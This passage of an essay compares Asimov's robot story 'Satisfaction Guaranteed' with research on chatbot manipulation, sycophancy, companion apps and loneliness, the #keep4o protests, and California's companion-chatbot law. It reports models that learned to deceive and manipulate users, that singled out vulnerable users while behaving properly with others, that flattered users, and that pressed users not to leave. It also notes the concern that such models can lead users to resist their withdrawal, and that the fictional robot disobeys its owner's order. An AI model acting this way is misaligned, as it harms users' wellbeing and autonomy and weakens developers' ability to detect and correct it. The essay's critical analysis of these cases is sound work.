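Like Claire with Tony, Corry knows that Alicia is a robot. Both are repelled at first, and both are cut off from other people when the robot offers sympathy. Their isolation explains more of their attachment than their sex does. Calvin might have reached a better diagnosis if she had asked who else Claire had to talk to.

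The cure is harder to defend because it barely addresses Claire's complaint that her husband thinks she has no brain. Tony praises her brain once, then gives her a haircut and a new wardrobe, redecorates her house and makes her neighbors envy her. He never suggests that she might do something with her mind. DeSure, drawing on Betty Friedan's research, describes how American women's magazines turned around 1949 from promoting independence to promoting dependence on men and devotion to the home. Suburban wives looked to them for advice on what to wear and what to want. Claire judges her house by such magazines, and Tony helps her meet their standard without questioning it. Calvin and Claire also come uncomfortably close to two of the stock female characters DeSure lists from science fiction, the frigid intellectual and the loyal little wife.

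Critics seldom seem to discuss this story by name, so these objections rest mainly on the text. Blaha gives it one sentence and singles out another Calvin story, "Galley Slave", for praise. Googe writes about *I, Robot*, which came out the year before this story. Dewan (2021), in *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, studies whether Asimov's robots count as persons, but uses six other works. A reader reviewing *The Complete Robot* on Worlds Without End calls it one of the better stories in the collection, but finds Asimov's treatment of women clumsy in the next story, "Lenny".

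The strongest point in the story's favor here is its portrait of Larry. Claire sees her own incompetence reflected in his impatience. On his way to the airport, he catches sight of Gladys, thinks of his wife as a "little fool", and wishes that somebody like Gladys had charge of the test. Claire says that things were all right when he was a student, so her sense of inadequacy developed over time, and Larry caused much of it. When she says something bitter about herself, Tony asks if he can help, which Larry never does. Seen this way, her attachment to a robot is explained more by her marriage than by her being a woman.

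Asimov lets Calvin punish Larry a little. Larry flinches at her remark about who deserves the promotion, and she hopes it hurt. But he keeps the promotion, and he now has what he wanted on the way to the airport, a wife who can hold her own against Gladys Claffern. He did nothing to earn this except leave Claire alone with Tony.

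## Manipulation and attachment in real AI systems

Writers on AI often cite Asimov but seldom seem to use "Satisfaction Guaranteed". Engineers usually start from the Three Laws. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), for example, quotes them, then turns to "Runaround" and the robot novels. Cal Newport's 2025 New Yorker essay, *What Isaac Asimov Reveals About Living with A.I.*, opens with "Robbie" and observes that the drama lies in how a mother feels about her daughter's relationship with a machine. This is close to Claire's story, except that the daughter, Gloria, is a child. Writers may use "Robbie" and "Runaround" more simply because both are in *I, Robot*, which came out too early to include "Satisfaction Guaranteed".

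Researchers have now documented chatbots manipulating people and users grieving for chatbots, so the comparison with Asimov's story is still worth making. But none of these chatbots has anything like a First Law. Instead, users' approval and the makers' commercial interests shaped them.

### Training on users' approval

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores can come from paid raters or from users clicking a thumbs-up button.

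In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. In one exchange, a therapy chatbot urged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard for a developer to spot. Extra safety training helped in some settings, but in others it backfired and made the manipulation subtler.

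Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but less than six months later OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days people were posting examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas. This is called sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to flatter or agree with users instead of telling them what is true or useful. OpenAI withdrew the update the same week. It later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test users seemed to like it.

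Tony resembles Williams and Carroll's models in how he chooses his target, but he isn't trying to win Claire's approval. She screamed when he caught her, and a robot trained on her ratings would have learned from that not to touch her. It would probably also have told her on the second morning that her living room was lovely as it was. Asimov's Herbie is closer to a sycophantic chatbot because he tells everybody what they hope to hear, though even he does it to spare them pain.

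Feedback from Claire would have restrained Tony, because at the time she disliked what he was doing. But users who enjoy a sycophantic model's flattery rate it highly, and training on those ratings makes it flatter them more.

### Companion apps that won't let users leave

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Its maker generally benefits from longer conversations, and so has a commercial interest in what happens when a user says goodbye. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied that moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

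The researchers had a GPT model pose as a human user on six companion apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a randomly chosen farewell, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some chatbots protested that the user was leaving too soon or offered something, such as a selfie, as an incentive to stay. Others implied that leaving would hurt them, pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye and kept talking. In the sixth type, the chatbot described physically holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm.

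On five of the apps, more than a third of the answers were manipulative on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative answers, so companion apps evidently don't need these tactics. In follow-up experiments with American adults, manipulative farewells increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app.

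Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether anyone at these companies wanted them. A model can learn to be clingy from the fiction and chat logs in its training data, or from training that rewards long conversations. The Sharkeys' view that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it fits this case better than Tony's, since Tony opened the curtains on purpose.

Tony's declaration is also a kind of farewell, and it uses several of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues list, including the last. But Tony gains nothing from it and isn't trying to stay. If Calvin is right about him, he is trying to improve the neighbors' opinion of Claire, whereas such a message from a companion app keeps a customer online.

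U.S. Robots hopes to sell a machine that does housework, so Calvin can treat a customer's love for it as a fault and order a redesign. But a companion app company sells something close to the attachment itself, and might have little left to sell if it removed that attachment.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Claire had almost nobody but Tony to talk to for three weeks, and she grew attached to him. We can't tell from cases like hers whether machines make people lonely or lonely people turn to machines. Researchers can only separate the two by deciding at random who uses a chatbot, and how.

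*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

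The random assignments made modest, mixed differences. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to do better than text at first, but lost the advantage among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much extra time to spend with it, so this finding is only a correlation. And since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show how they would have fared without it.

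Surveys have the same limitation. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most were far less isolated than Claire. They may instead confide in AI because they find it easier. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a Young Life survey in which most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Claire confided in Tony about her marriage on their second morning together.

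Better evidence about cause came in November 2026 from a randomized trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who gave them up for fourteen days ended up less lonely than those who did so for one. The effect was small (a coefficient of −0.10), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 3% of the time. It had not faded two weeks after they resumed using AI. The fourteen-day group also met more people face to face and spent longer with them.

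This result is surprising because 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, not for company. They described asking other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspect that an assistant can cut people off from one another just by being useful. The trial doesn't settle what happens to people who treat a chatbot as a friend. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

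This is closer to Claire's situation than the research on companions is. Tony was there to do housework, but she asked him for advice on curtains and lipstick that she might have asked a friend for if the company had allowed her visitors. But Tony also sent her out to the shops and talked her into giving a party. Her social life was busier by the end of the trial, although it depended on a lie.

None of this supports Calvin's idea that falling for a machine is something women do. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people whose chatbot spoke in the voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Calvin could cite that as a reason to change Tony's deep voice, but the finding applied to men as well. In 2023, after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, Reuters interviewed a man in Denver who had come to think of his chatbot as his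 wife and said she was now a shell of her former self. Like Claire, he was lonely and bored at home when he started using the app, in his case because of the pandemic.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

The nearest real counterpart to Tony's removal also involves GPT-4o, the model with the sycophantic update. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default in place of GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly, under the hashtag #keep4o, that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model for good in February 2026.

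Many of the protesters wrote as if somebody had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, quotes a user who had named the chatbot Hugh and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Another wrote that they had lost a digital friend. Similar comments appeared in Japanese. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in English and Japanese, translates one from a user who "cried all morning" and asked to have the earlier model back. But it also includes ordinary product complaints, such as that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

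Posts under the hashtag expressed more than grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 of them by theme. About 15% describe people's experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more concern OpenAI's response and whether users could still trust the company. Another 11% are about the campaign. These figures come from people who cared enough to join a protest, so we can't infer from them how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users in general.

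Protesters called the newer models cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this clinically and didn't find that the newer models had lost their empathy. If that is right, people may have missed a familiar manner more than any kindness the new models lacked. In that case, a more considerate replacement wouldn't have consoled them, and Claire could well find the rebuilt TN model soulless too, however carefully Calvin's engineers designed it.

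Claire doesn't get to say goodbye to Tony either, since the car takes him while she is crying upstairs. But she has known for three weeks that he will go, while ChatGPT's users had no such warning in August 2025. Her feelings are also more divided, because she is horrified to find that she cares for a machine, whereas the #keep4o users mostly insisted that their bond was real and deserved respect.

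The protesters also got some of what they wanted, at least for six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that this is a safety problem in its own right. A model that is good at responding to people's emotions can lead them to fight its withdrawal, which may be bad if the company has good reasons to withdraw it. U.S. Robots never faced this problem because Tony had only one user, and she wasn't allowed to tell anyone about him.

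### What lawmakers and developers now require

California passed one of the first American laws on AI companions, SB 243, in October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, and simple voice assistants that don't form relationships. Tony would probably count as a companion under this law, even if U.S. Robots described him as a household robot.

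The law's main tool is disclosure. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it isn't. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images or urging them into sexual conduct. Every operator needs a procedure for handling talk of suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 must report each year how often it refers users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

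Hardly any of this would have helped Claire, who knew from the start that Tony was a robot. The salesman at the dress salon, who took Tony for her secretary, has the best claim to a notice of anyone in the story.

The law does not prohibit manipulation or encouraging attachment as such, so a companion app can still send an adult user pleading messages at every goodbye. An early draft would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction. A later bill, SB 300, would amend the section that contains the notices and the self-harm procedure. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, an Assembly committee approved the bill 12 to 1 in July 2026 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

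OpenAI's rules go further on both subjects. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In the same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. This is roughly the kind of redesign Calvin wanted. In August 2026 the company clarified the Spec's principles on relationships with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

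A passage in the October 2026 version, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), could almost be about Tony. It rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which was the trouble with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that undermines people's agency and risks paternalism. A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them think again, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually choose as a choice they have already made.

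By this standard, Tony could have told Claire that she seemed to be judging herself by Gladys Claffern, and he could have offered to make Gladys jealous, but he would have had to ask before doing it. When Claire told him to go down to the basement, he could have warned her that she was missing an opportunity, but then he should have gone. Instead, the First Law leads him to act without asking and to disobey her order.

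KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz thinks the document is solid on the whole but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Claire's case would be difficult, since explaining the compliment beforehand would have spoiled it.
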